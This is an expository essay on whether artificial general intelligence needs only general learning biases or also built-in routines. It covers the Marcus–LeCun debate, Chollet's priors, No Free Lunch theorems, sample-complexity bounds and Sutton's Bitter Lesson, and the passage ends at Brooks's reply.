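# General learning biases or built-in routines: what an artificial general intelligence must start with

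## The two positions and the terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and perform about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. Its designer must decide what it contains before it has any experience. This includes a learning algorithm and a format for sensor data, and may also include knowledge or ready-made procedures. Philosophers and psychologists have long debated the same question about people. Nativists hold that much of the mind is inborn, while empiricists hold that nearly all of it comes from experience.

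AI researchers tend towards one of two positions. Some hold that a learner needs only a few general preferences, such as for relating things that lie close together or for building wholes out of parts, and can learn the rest. Others hold that a general learner also needs specific equipment from the start, such as the notion of a lasting object or a routine for navigating. The two positions overlap more than their slogans suggest, and seeing how they differ requires a few definitions.

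### Biases, routines and a robot in a strange building

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. A learner that has seen four points on a straight line can continue with the line, or with a curve that passes through all four points but bends between them. Both fit the points, so any prediction of a fifth depends on a preference the learner had before seeing the first four.

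Designers can build in such preferences in several ways. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, give the example of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training changes step by step. To encourage the network to recognise a pattern wherever it appears in an image, the designer can use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position. The designer can also average the network's answers over shifted copies of the image or add shifted copies to the training data. Goyal and Bengio add that some biases arise unintentionally.

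A general bias is an inductive bias that applies across many tasks but produces no useful behaviour before learning. One example is locality, the assumption that nearby inputs (pixels, words, moments) are more closely related than distant ones. Another is a hierarchical bias, the preference for explanations built from parts nested within larger parts. A built-in routine is a procedure, supplied by a designer or genome, that works on a particular kind of task before any learning.

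Suppose a robot has to reach a particular room in a building it has never seen. One designer gives it a shortest-path planner, which needs no training and treats the building as a grid of free and blocked cells. The planner numbers the free cells next to the robot 1, their free neighbours 2, and so on outward until it reaches the goal. It then follows the numbers back down to find a route. Where the map has gaps, the planner can treat unseen cells as free and plan again whenever the robot meets a wall.

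Another designer gives the robot only a network that favours local patterns. The network's weights and the robot's turns are both random at first. The bias helps later, because whatever the network learns about a door on the left of the robot's view applies at once to a door on the right.

The robot could also get an empty map module, a block of memory laid out as a grid that a network can write to and read from. The network has not learned to use the grid, so at first it writes noise and reads noise back.

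The working test for distinguishing a built-in routine from a general learning bias is whether the component does anything useful before learning. The planner does, provided that another part of the robot supplies a map, so it is a built-in routine. The local network is useless until it learns, and so is the map module. But it would be odd to call the map module a general bias, because it suits only one kind of task; a grid of places is little help in translating French. How soon a component becomes useful and how widely it applies are therefore separate matters, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one.

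The test also needs a starting point, and "before learning" has to mean before any training at all. A network that has practised in ten thousand simulated buildings may do well on its first day in a real one, but that skill comes from earlier training. Some people count evolution as a slow form of learning, which would make an animal's inborn equipment learned as well. The psychologist Gary Marcus objects in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that this stretches "learning" to cover every position in the debate, from Locke's to Plato's, and resolves nothing. He is right that the relabelling changes no design decision, because someone still has to choose what the individual machine starts with.

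### From the child machine to the debate of 2017

Alan Turing raised this question about machines before AI had a name. Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it.

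Turing supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped this was true because something like such a brain would then be easy to program. But he wrote that opinions might vary on how complex the child machine should be, and he described an alternative with a complete system of logical inference built in and a memory filled largely with definitions and propositions. He proposed to choose a design by trial and error. The experimenter teaches one child machine, sees how well it learns, and then tries another. In this process, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. As Proudfoot (2017) recounts in *Child Machines*, this upbringing was to end with a machine that could modify its own instructions and make its own choices, and Turing would call the machine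 grown up only when it could do so.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, favoured starting with more built in. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) argued that the world has its own structures and that evolution has given brains ways of recognising them. For example, objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them and usually move continuously, and a child very likely interprets its senses on those assumptions from the start. In slides for a later talk of the same name, McCarthy (2007) contrasted this child with what he called the Lockean baby, a blank slate that builds knowledge by associating stimuli. He bet that such a baby would take a long time to infer that three-dimensional objects exist, and he knew of no AI system that had done so.

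McCarthy observed that every attempt since the 1950s to build an artificial baby had failed, and he blamed designs that assumed nothing but sensations (quoted and discussed in Sparks 2001, *McCarthy: The Well Designed Child*). The inference is weak, since slow computers and too little data would have produced the same failures.

McCarthy's list of useful equipment for a robot child includes assumptions about the world, such as that objects are more stable than their appearances and that motion is continuous. But it also includes a "grammar of goal regression", the recognition that to do A one must first do B, and to do B one must first do C. This is the core of a planner, and it is about as close as anyone in this history comes to asking for a built-in routine of thought.

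He also saw the danger of building in too much. One of his challenges was to make a robot baby that could pass an experiment from psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work, in which infants appear to infer a collision behind a screen. The robot might start with knowledge about collisions and about hidden objects, but it should not start with the two already combined.

Nils Nilsson, another of the field's early leaders, tried to combine the two positions. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) takes its goal from his 2005 article, which proposed general-purpose, educable systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do for pay. He advised starting from "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities". This can be read to mean that designers should build in only what education requires, and expect that to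 be a lot. Adams and colleagues adopt the stricter requirement that nobody should have to reprogram the agent for a new task. A shortest-path planner can meet this requirement, unlike a separate route-finder written for each building.

The best-known public clash came at New York University on 5 October 2017, between Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Marcus brought ten candidates for what an AI system should have from the start:

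- representations of objects;
- structured, algebraic representations;
- operations over variables, that is, rules that apply to whatever fills a slot;
- the distinction between a type and a token, between chairs in general and this chair;
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals;
- a way to represent affordances, the actions that an object makes possible;
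- spatiotemporal contiguity;
- causality;
- translational invariance, by which a thing remains the same thing when it moves across the field of view;
- a capacity for cost-benefit analysis.

The moderator, philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list. According to Marcus, LeCun replied that none of the ten items needed to be innate, and he proposed no others.

That account comes from LeCun's opponent, and it seems to conflict with LeCun's own work. Convolution, the technique he is best known for, builds translational invariance into a network, and Marcus quotes LeCun's 1989 paper on the need to build in prior knowledge of the task if a network is to generalise well. The two statements are compatible if "need" is read strictly, since an engineer can find it worthwhile to build in something that a learner with enough data could have picked up unaided. Much of the disagreement is about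 whether built-in structure is necessary or merely saves time.

The items on Marcus's list vary more than the heated debate suggests. He took the computational primitives from his own earlier work and the conceptual primitives from Spelke's. Spatiotemporal contiguity and translational invariance are general biases by any reasonable definition. Representations of paths and obstacles are much more like the robot's map module, although none of the ten items is a complete procedure for a task.

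### Sorting what is innate

To say what the two sides disagree about, Marcus writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge, and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and only a minimal *a*, such as an operation that adjusts weights in response to reward. In the robot, the planner's numbering procedure belongs to *a*, and the grid it runs on belongs to *r*. A floor plan stored in advance would belong to *k*.

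The formula sorts the factors into categories, but it can't be used for calculation because f is unspecified and the variables have no units. The categories also overlap. Marcus, for example, counts the look-ahead search in a game-playing program partly under a and partly under r. Each of the three innate variables may also be domain-specific or domain-general, so two machines with the same quantities of a, r and k could represent opposite positions in the debate.

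François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, instead sorts by content what a mind assumes or can do before experience, which he calls priors. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes three kinds. Low-level priors concern the body and senses, and include reflexes such as an infant's grasp. Meta-learning priors govern how a learner acquires knowledge, and include the assumptions that information in the world has a modular and hierarchical structure, that events have causes, and that things are continuous in space and time. High-level knowledge priors concern what is in the world, such as objects, agents with goals, and the layout of space.

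Chollet takes his knowledge priors from core knowledge, the hypothesis that infants start with specific systems for objects, agents, number and geometry. The object system leads infants to expect that objects move as connected wholes, do not suddenly appear or vanish, and do not act on each other at a distance. The agent system leads them to treat some objects as having intentions and pursuing goals efficiently. The number system lets them represent small numbers and compare, add and subtract them. The geometry system represents distance, orientation, and the difference between inside and outside, and according to Chollet it underlies people's ability to navigate easily.

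The count of four is not firm. In an email that Marcus reproduces, Spelke lists at least six systems, separating social beings from agents and the geometry used for navigation from the geometry used to recognise objects. She doubts that there are many more, because each additional system would make it harder for the infant to work out which one applies. Chollet also expects a short list, but his reason is that evolution can pass very little information into genes, and only about features of the world that stay stable for a very long time.

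Chollet's categories also overlap. He acknowledges in a footnote that the neural machinery for navigating in two dimensions can count either as a specialised meta-learning prior or as a knowledge prior about the world. A brain that lays out places on a map has a good way of learning the layout of buildings, but it has also, in effect, assumed something true about them. Whether navigation counts as a "general bias" or as "specific knowledge" can therefore depend on how someone describes it, and counting innate items will not settle the question.

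Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AGI designs modelled on the brain, says in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) that a system learns from scratch if its outputs start out no better than chance and become useful only through learning. An empty flash drive qualifies, and so does a network with random weights. The system may still have elaborate learning rules, rules for turning what it has learned into output, a wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning in each part, all of them innate, so learning from scratch is different from starting as a blank slate. Even a system with fifty thousand different learning algorithms in fifty thousand places would count as learning from scratch.

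The definition also excludes hard-wired routines that have one or a few adjustable quantities. Animal brains contain some circuits of this kind; Byrnes mentions one in rodents that in effect counts fights won and raises aggression accordingly. Such a circuit changes with experience but does not learn from scratch, and neither would a shortest-path planner that keeps farther from walls after every scrape. A rough way to tell such routines from systems that learn from scratch is to ask whether a bigger version would work better after training, a question that makes sense for a network but hardly for a single adjustable quantity.

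Byrnes complicates the choice between biases and routines with a hypothetical bird that can innately judge what a good song sounds like but does not innately know how to sing one. The bird could learn by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with the song. A designer can likewise start a machine with a standard for judging results instead of a procedure, and a general learner then has to find the procedure.

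The robot's three components come out as follows when one applies all these schemes to them.

| Component | Useful before learning? | Place in f(a, r, k, e) | Kind of prior | Learns from scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path planner | Yes, given a map | Mostly a, with its grid in r | Knowledge of space | No |
| Network that favours local patterns | No | a and r | Meta-learning | Yes |
| Empty map module | No | r | Meta-learning or knowledge | Yes |

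### Where the positions lie

The participants can be ordered by how much they think an artificial general intelligence must start with, though most of them took these positions between 2016 and 2020 and may have changed their views since. LeCun, according to Marcus, is at the low end. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), belongs near him because his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" favours general methods that use more computation over built-in human knowledge.

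Goyal and Bengio start from the hypothesis that a few principles, rather than an encyclopaedic list of tricks, explain intelligence in people and animals. They think a learner needs more of these principles than today's networks have. Among other things, they propose that a learner should assume that high-level variables play causal roles, that each piece of knowledge involves only a few variables, and that changes in the world usually have a local cause. They consider more data and computing power important but not sufficient. Dileep George, who builds models of the visual cortex, holds a similar view. He looks to the brain for biases that are strong enough to make learning fast and general enough to apply to most human tasks.

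Chollet goes further and wants the principles of core knowledge hard-coded into general AI systems. Brenden Lake and colleagues proposed a similar set of starting points in 2016, though according to Marcus they were careful not to claim that these must be innate. Marcus wants the most built in of anyone in the current debate. He came to think his list of ten was too short because it left out time and perhaps the ability to infer what others intend.

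Even Marcus does not call for a built-in routine wherever one would help. He suggests that people probably learn to think several moves ahead in a game by combining concepts of time, causality and intentions with a sense of costs and benefits. He would build more into machines, and he expects different kinds of task to have their own innate requirements, such as tree search for board games.

Almost no one holds either extreme position. Chollet recalls that the view of the mind as a collection of ready-made programs once so dominated AI that textbooks before the mid-1980s often left out learning. He thinks both that view and the blank slate are probably wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* finds serious difficulties with both radical empiricism and massive modularity, the thesis that the mind consists very largely of specialised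 modules. A pure blank slate is incoherent because, as Spelke and Kinzler point out in *Innateness, Learning, and Rationality*, any learning mechanism needs unlearned abilities to take in its inputs and draw inferences from them. Nativists also insist on a role for learning, and Marcus describes much of the inborn equipment that he and his allies have in mind as machinery for learning.

The disagreement is over how specific the built-in structure must be, and the answer depends largely on how easily and safely a learner can get examples. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise" because a learner with weaker biases can often make up the difference with more examples, sometimes vastly more. This favours less built-in structure where examples are easy to get, as in a simulated building, but not where getting them is difficult or dangerous. Marcus gives the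 case of a young ibex on a cliff, which might not survive learning its footing by falling, and he sees similar advantages in a robot that leaves the factory already able to walk.

Specific built-in equipment also has drawbacks. Priors can be wrong, and Goyal and Bengio note that the harm is clearest when data are plentiful, because by then the learner could have found something better. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Marcus that most of his colleagues regard hand-written rules as useful engineering that contributes little to a theory of general intelligence. Chollet raises a measurement problem that applies equally to both sides, including his own. A designer can reach any level of skill at a known task with either unlimited priors or unlimited training data, so that skill does not show how well the system would cope with a new task.

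Comparing different kinds of starting equipment across a broad range of tasks would help settle the debate. As of 2018, Marcus knew of no systematic comparison of this kind, and he conceded that this made the case for building in more the weaker half of his argument.

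## What learning theory says about built-in assumptions

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples and how many examples it needs. Learning theorists have proved that a learner must start with some assumptions, and they can roughly estimate how much an assumption reduces the examples and computing time needed. They cannot determine from the theory what an AGI should start with.

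### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose a robot must learn which doors it can push open. Each door either has or lacks a handle, a window and a red sign, which makes eight kinds of door. A rule assigns "opens" or "stays shut" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After the robot has tried six kinds, four rules still fit the results, one for each way the two untried kinds could turn out. Whatever the robot predicts for those two, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the last. If all the rules are equally likely, it gets an average of one of the two right, the same as it would by tossing a coin.

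The No Free Lunch theorem generalises this example. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short version for classification, the task of assigning labels to inputs. If every possible labelling is equally likely, any learner has an expected error of (|Y| − 1)/|Y| on inputs outside its training data, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. The expected error is a half for two labels and nine tenths for ten, because the labels in the training data then carry no information about any other label.

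A second version of the no-free-lunch theorem does not assume that all problems are equally likely. It states that every learner does badly on some task at which another learner would succeed. *No-Free-Lunch Theorem for ML* (2026) proves this version in a form that a computer can check line by line.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product that measures how well the learner's biases match the problems that actually occur. If all problems are equally likely, no learner matches better than any other. For any two learners, the first's total advantage on the problems where it does better then equals the second's total advantage on the problems where it does better. This applies even to cross-validation, the practice of choosing between models by testing them on examples held back from training. If cross-validation works,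 it does so partly because of the kinds of problems people encounter.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that the theorems show only that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must contain an inductive bias.

The theorem does not establish how specific the bias has to be. It therefore does not show that designers must tailor algorithms to a particular domain, although Lattimore and Hutter observe that people often cite it for this purpose. A preference for simple rules is already a bias, and a learner with that preference can do better than coin-tossing if simple rules are more common in the world than complicated ones. (Lattimore and Hutter mention some unequal distributions under which all learners still tie.) The theorem also does not support Marcus over LeCun, since a learner with extensive knowledge about doors still scores one half when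 averaged over all 256 rules. Goyal and Bengio correctly take the theorem to mean that no completely general-purpose learner exists, but "completely" here includes problems with no pattern at all, which people can't solve either.

### One broad preference for many domains

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that one broad bias can serve most real problems because those problems share low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A million 1s have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about a million bits long. Short programs are scarce, so a random string has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of having a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself. Treating all datasets as equally likely therefore means assuming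 that data almost never have a pattern, but real datasets compress well.

Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks also have this bias towards simplicity. They took tables of data about clicks, airline delays and other subjects, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on the resulting pictures. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the networks' built-in assumption of locality was wrong. The networks still predicted well on new rows, and a bound based on how compressible the trained networks were accounted for most of this success. In another test, Goldblum and colleagues generated strings of ten binary digits from untrained GPT-2 language models with random weights. These models already had a bias towards simplicity, producing repetitive strings exponentially more often than irregular ones.

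This is good evidence that a learner can succeed despite a mismatched bias. It is weaker evidence that one broad bias is enough, because a learner can do well on a table of data and still need many more examples than a better-suited learner would. Repetition in ten digits is also a very modest form of simplicity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) supports the general finding, but it describes simplicity as probably one of many biases in such networks and does not fully explain why they generalise so well.

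Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how reliably a designer can choose a bias by testing models on data. If the designer tests 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best, there is a 99% probability that its error on new data will exceed its test error by less than 3.4 percentage points. So few examples suffice because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In principle, then, a designer who cannot decide between two biases can try both. The calculation does not cover the work of training 100 million models, and Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical.

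### What an assumption is worth in examples

The same logarithm gives a rough value for any built-in assumption. Let H be the hypothesis class, meaning the set of rules a learner can consider, and |H| the number of rules in it. Suppose that one of them is correct and that the learner picks any rule that fits all its examples. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives the standard result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has an error of at most ε on new data if the number of examples m satisfies

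m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In the proof, a bad rule is one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

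Suppose the designer builds in an assumption that rules out 100 bits of hypotheses, dividing |H| by 2¹⁰⁰. This lowers ln|H| by 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. At ε = 0.01, the bound falls by about 6,900 examples, or 69 for each bit. The reduction is the same whether the learner started with 2²⁰⁰ rules or 2²⁰⁰⁰.

These numbers of examples are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer. A floor plan of ten by ten cells, each free or blocked, also contains 100 bits. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound for a robot learning this plan from scratch is about 7,400 looks at random cells. But after about 920 random looks, the robot has a 99% chance of having seen every cell. The bound also assumes independent examples, which a robot walking down a corridor does not get.

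In the bound, built-in assumptions save more examples when no available rule is perfect. The Illinois notes then give m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²), where ε is now the largest allowed gap between a rule's error on the examples and its true error. At ε = 0.01, assumptions that shrink H by 100 bits, a factor of 2^100, lower the bound by about 347,000 examples.

### Locality and shared weights

Convolution combines two general biases, locality and weight sharing, and counting the weights gives a first idea of how much each one rules out. A layer that turns a 32×32 greyscale image into another 32×32 grid of numbers has 1,024 × 1,024 weights if it is fully connected, meaning that every output depends on every pixel. Locality restricts each output to a 3×3 patch of pixels, which leaves nine weights per output. Weight sharing then uses the same nine weights for every output. The last column of the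 table applies the first bound above, assuming eight bits per weight and ε = δ = 0.01.

| Layer | Weights | Multiplications per image | Examples in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 581 million |
| Local 3×3 connections | 9,216 | 9,216 | about 5.1 million |
| Local with shared weights | 9 | 9,216 | about 5,500 |

The table does not prove that convolution helps, because training could make the largest layer compute the same function as the smallest by setting most of its million weights to zero and making the remaining ones match. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) explain in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that this is why nobody had proved a gap in sample efficiency, and that a proof has to account for what the training algorithm finds.

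Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose someone rotates all the data, replacing the inputs with mixtures of one another in a way that preserves distances. A fully connected network that starts with random weights drawn from a bell curve will, after ordinary gradient descent, make the same predictions as before. Because of this symmetry, it learns every rotated version of a task as easily as the original, and it needs enough examples to tell all these versions apart.

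In the paper's main task, the input is a list of 2d random numbers, and the label indicates whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares. Fully connected networks trained this way need at least on the order of d² examples, while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs does not grow with d.

Some popular training methods, such as Adam, break the rotation symmetry but still treat all orderings of the pixels alike. For these methods, Li and colleagues use a task in which a row of d pixels is black except for two white ones, and the learner must tell whether the white pixels are side by side or separated by one black pixel. A learner that treats all orderings alike needs at least d/10 examples to bring its average error down to a quarter, which is at least 103 examples when d = 1,024. At that size, nine examples give a convolutional network a 99% chance of making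 no errors, provided that training finds a setting of its weights that fits them.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that comparing the two halves of an input is unlike recognising a cat, which is a local pattern that can appear anywhere. In their own task, an image consists of k patches of d pixels each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a faint pattern or its negative, and the others contain only noise. The learner must tell whether the image contains the pattern or its negative.

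Up to constants and the noise level, a fully connected network needs at least k²d examples, a local network without weight sharing needs at least kd, and a convolutional network needs about k + d. The fully connected network needs one factor of k to find where the patches are and another to learn the pattern separately in each patch. Locality removes the first requirement, and weight sharing removes the second. For a 32×32 image cut into k = 64 patches of d = 16 pixels, the three expressions come to 65,536, 1,024 and 80. Because the constants are left out, these figures show how the requirements grow but don't predict the actual number of examples.

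These proofs concern small networks and artificial tasks, so only experiments can show how much the two biases help in trained image networks. The proofs show that an assumption that contains no information about cats can eliminate most of the examples a learner would otherwise need, and that this reduction grows with the size of the image. Those who favour a few general biases need results of this kind.

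### The theoretical case against routines

The strongest argument against built-in routines comes from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method uses every program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then predicts by weighted vote. Lattimore and Hutter call this bias towards short programs universal because it favours no class of structured problems over another. If the data follow a fixed rule, the length of the shortest program for that rule limits the total number of errors the method ever makes.

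Suppose a designer adds a ready-made program p, such as the shortest-path planner. Goldblum and colleagues use an inequality that limits what p can save:

K(Y|X) ≤ K(Y|X,p) + K(p) + 2 log₂K(p) + c

K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the labels Y from the inputs X. K(Y|X,p) is the same length when p is already given, K(p) is the length of p in its shortest form, and c is a small constant. The inequality holds because a learner without p can always include p in its own program. Building in p therefore shortens the program by at most about K(p).

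A planner that fits into 1,000 bytes is at most 8,000 bits long, and the logarithmic term adds 26. A universal learner that had to discover the planner would incur this penalty once and then use the planner in every later building. Over a million buildings, the penalty averages less than a hundredth of a bit per building. It is smaller for simpler procedures, and Lattimore and Hutter put the constants for simple transformations and encodings at around 100 to 500. By this reasoning, the head start a learner gets from a built-in routine matters less as experience accumulates.

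The argument also applies to locality, which takes only a few lines of code to describe. Anyone who uses it to dismiss planners must also dismiss convolution, so the argument supports only a preference for simplicity, not the short list of biases that most participants want.

Even the bare preference for short programs has some built-in content, because a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for shortest paths, the planner adds almost nothing to a program's length. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can matter a fair amount when there is little data, but in their example they expect such effects to disappear beyond about 1,000 inputs for any natural choice.

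### Computing time and scarce data

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (George, 2017) compares a universal intelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, easy to imagine but impossible to build, because it would need something like infinite computing power or infinite data. Even a limited version of the method is impractical. Finding a 100-bit program by trying every candidate means searching about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion a second. By the earlier bound, ruling out the wrong candidates takes at most 6,900 examples. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the program's length, but the time for a blind search doubles with every bit. The constant in the Solomonoff argument measures only bits, so it leaves out search time, which is the larger obstacle.

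Gradient descent avoids blind search by following small improvements, but it fails where there are none to follow. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) studies tasks in which the label depends on a few neighbouring inputs. Convolutional networks of moderate size learn such patterns in a reasonable time, and so do local networks without shared weights. The benefit on these tasks therefore comes from locality alone. As Lahoti and colleagues summarise the argument, the signal that gradient descent follows is too weak in fully connected networks for a machine of finite precision to use. Here the bias saves computing time, and more examples would not give the same saving.

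A network may be unable to learn some short programs however long it trains. Goldblum and colleagues, who favour broad learners, concede that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot run many simple algorithms that would generalise well. The robot's planner is plausibly one of these, since it numbers cells outward in rounds, and a large enough building needs more rounds than any fixed limit allows. A designer can loosen the limit by letting the network run for more steps and giving it external memory, without building in the planner itself.

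The Solomonoff argument also assumes ample data. A one-time penalty of 8,000 bits is trivial over an unlimited lifetime, but at 69 examples per bit it comes to about 550,000 examples, which is a lot if each one requires walking a robot through a building. Lattimore and Hutter add that the limit on total errors doesn't specify when they will occur. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a robot that makes them all in its first week and is damaged in a fall.

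The data must be varied as well as plentiful. Lattimore and Hutter describe sixteen four-digit binary strings, each labelled with its own first digit. A learner that prefers simple rules and sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably settle on "always 0", the simplest rule that fits, and then mislabel the other eight. The errors come from the narrow sample, since the preference for simplicity worked as intended.

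### When the assumption is wrong

All these savings depend on the assumption being true. The harm from a false assumption depends on whether the designer imposed it as a hard constraint, which removes some rules altogether, or as a soft preference, which makes them harder to reach. Convolution is a hard constraint because training cannot make a convolutional layer use different weights in different places. According to lecture notes from the University of Delaware, a more restricted class of rules protects better against overfitting, or fitting accidents in the training data, but brings a stronger bias.

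Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that designers should nearly always choose the soft version. He uses a bound in which each rule h has a prior probability P(h), fixed before the learner sees any data. For errors measured from 0 to 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

true error ≤ error on the examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Suppose δ = 0.01 and the designer wants the square root to be at most 0.05. If the true rule had a prior probability of one half, about 1,060 examples are enough. If the designer wrongly gave it a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the figure rises to about 14,800. If the designer excluded it, P(h) is zero, the logarithm is infinite, and no number of examples is enough. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory (2021)* describes the result of a starting assumption that rules out what later proves true as "an absurdly stubborn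 set of beliefs".

Wilson's view that learning does not require restricting the hypothesis class is compatible with the No Free Lunch theorem, which Princeton University's *Theoretical Machine Learning* presents as proof that learning is impossible without such a restriction. The two concern different guarantees. The guarantee in the Princeton notes requires one number of examples that is enough whatever the true rule is. In Wilson's bound, the number depends on the true rule, and it is small only for rules the designer thought likely.

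Designers can soften a constraint in several ways. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) lists penalties added to the training objective, auxiliary constraints, and skip connections, which let a signal bypass part of a network. To soften the constraints of convolution, Wilson suggests starting with a fully connected network and penalising both the weights that a convolutional network would lack and any differences between the weights that it would share. He also reports earlier experiments with a soft preference for rotational symmetry. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, the soft preference worked as well as a hard constraint. It worked much better than the hard constraint where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

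Goldblum and colleagues got a similar result by combining a small image network that does well on small datasets with a large transformer that does well on large ones. They penalized reliance on the transformer, and the combined model did well on both small and large datasets.

Soft constraints require more computation, however. The softened convolutional layer stores and multiplies by all 1,048,576 of its weights, while the hard version needs 9,216 multiplications, and the combined image network requires training both of its parts. A hard constraint therefore makes sense when the designer is sure of the assumption or short of computing power.

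A designer can soften a routine too. The robot's planner could propose each turn, and a trained network could overrule it at a small penalty. The robot would find its way on the first day, as it would with a fixed planner, but after enough failures it could learn that a door on the shortest route is locked every evening.

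## The record of game-playing programs

Games provide the longest practical record of how useful built-in assumptions are in working systems. Programmers have worked on the same few games for decades. Some have written expert knowledge into their programs, while others have let programs search and learn, and matches show which program is stronger.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a general rule from this record. Sutton notes that the price of computation had fallen exponentially for decades. But a researcher whose project lasts a few years tends to treat computing power as fixed, and then about the only way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the task. In his account, this helps at first, but much more computing power soon arrives, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the program and make it less able to use that power. Progress levels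 off, and the breakthrough comes from a rival method that improves with more computation. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

Sutton gives four cases. IBM's Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand. The chess case supports his argument less clearly than he suggests, because Deep Blue also scored positions with a large set of hand-designed chess features.

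Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods that can discover things like "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", not simple ways of thinking about them. Space, objects and agents are all on the core-knowledge list, so he rejects what Chollet and Marcus want to build in. Symmetries are harder for him to reject, because he also speaks well of modern vision networks for using convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are built-in symmetries. His own examples therefore allow a few general biases.

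Rogers (2026) distinguishes two readings of the essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all a designer needs, and the "soft" reading is that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation. Sutton's later remarks fit the soft reading. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that search and learning had "totally won", but he also called the lesson an observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy. He said that a designer can always start from human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He suggested that people become locked into the knowledge-based approach, though he said this was speculation.

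Sutton said in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it and learning "should be friends". He also thinks that today's learning methods need more than additional computing power. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and asking for fundamentally new ideas.

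His own proposed design has a good deal built in. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns continually, and every weight has its own learning speed, which the system also learns. The agent forms abstractions in five steps: it constructs a feature, sets itself a subtask based on that feature, learns a way to do the subtask, learns a model of what doing it leads to, and plans with the model. None of these mechanisms is specific to rooms or objects, but the ability to plan is built in.

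### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. For example, people designed convolution, which builds in translational invariance. Brooks thinks a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this for itself. People also design each network's architecture and training regime.

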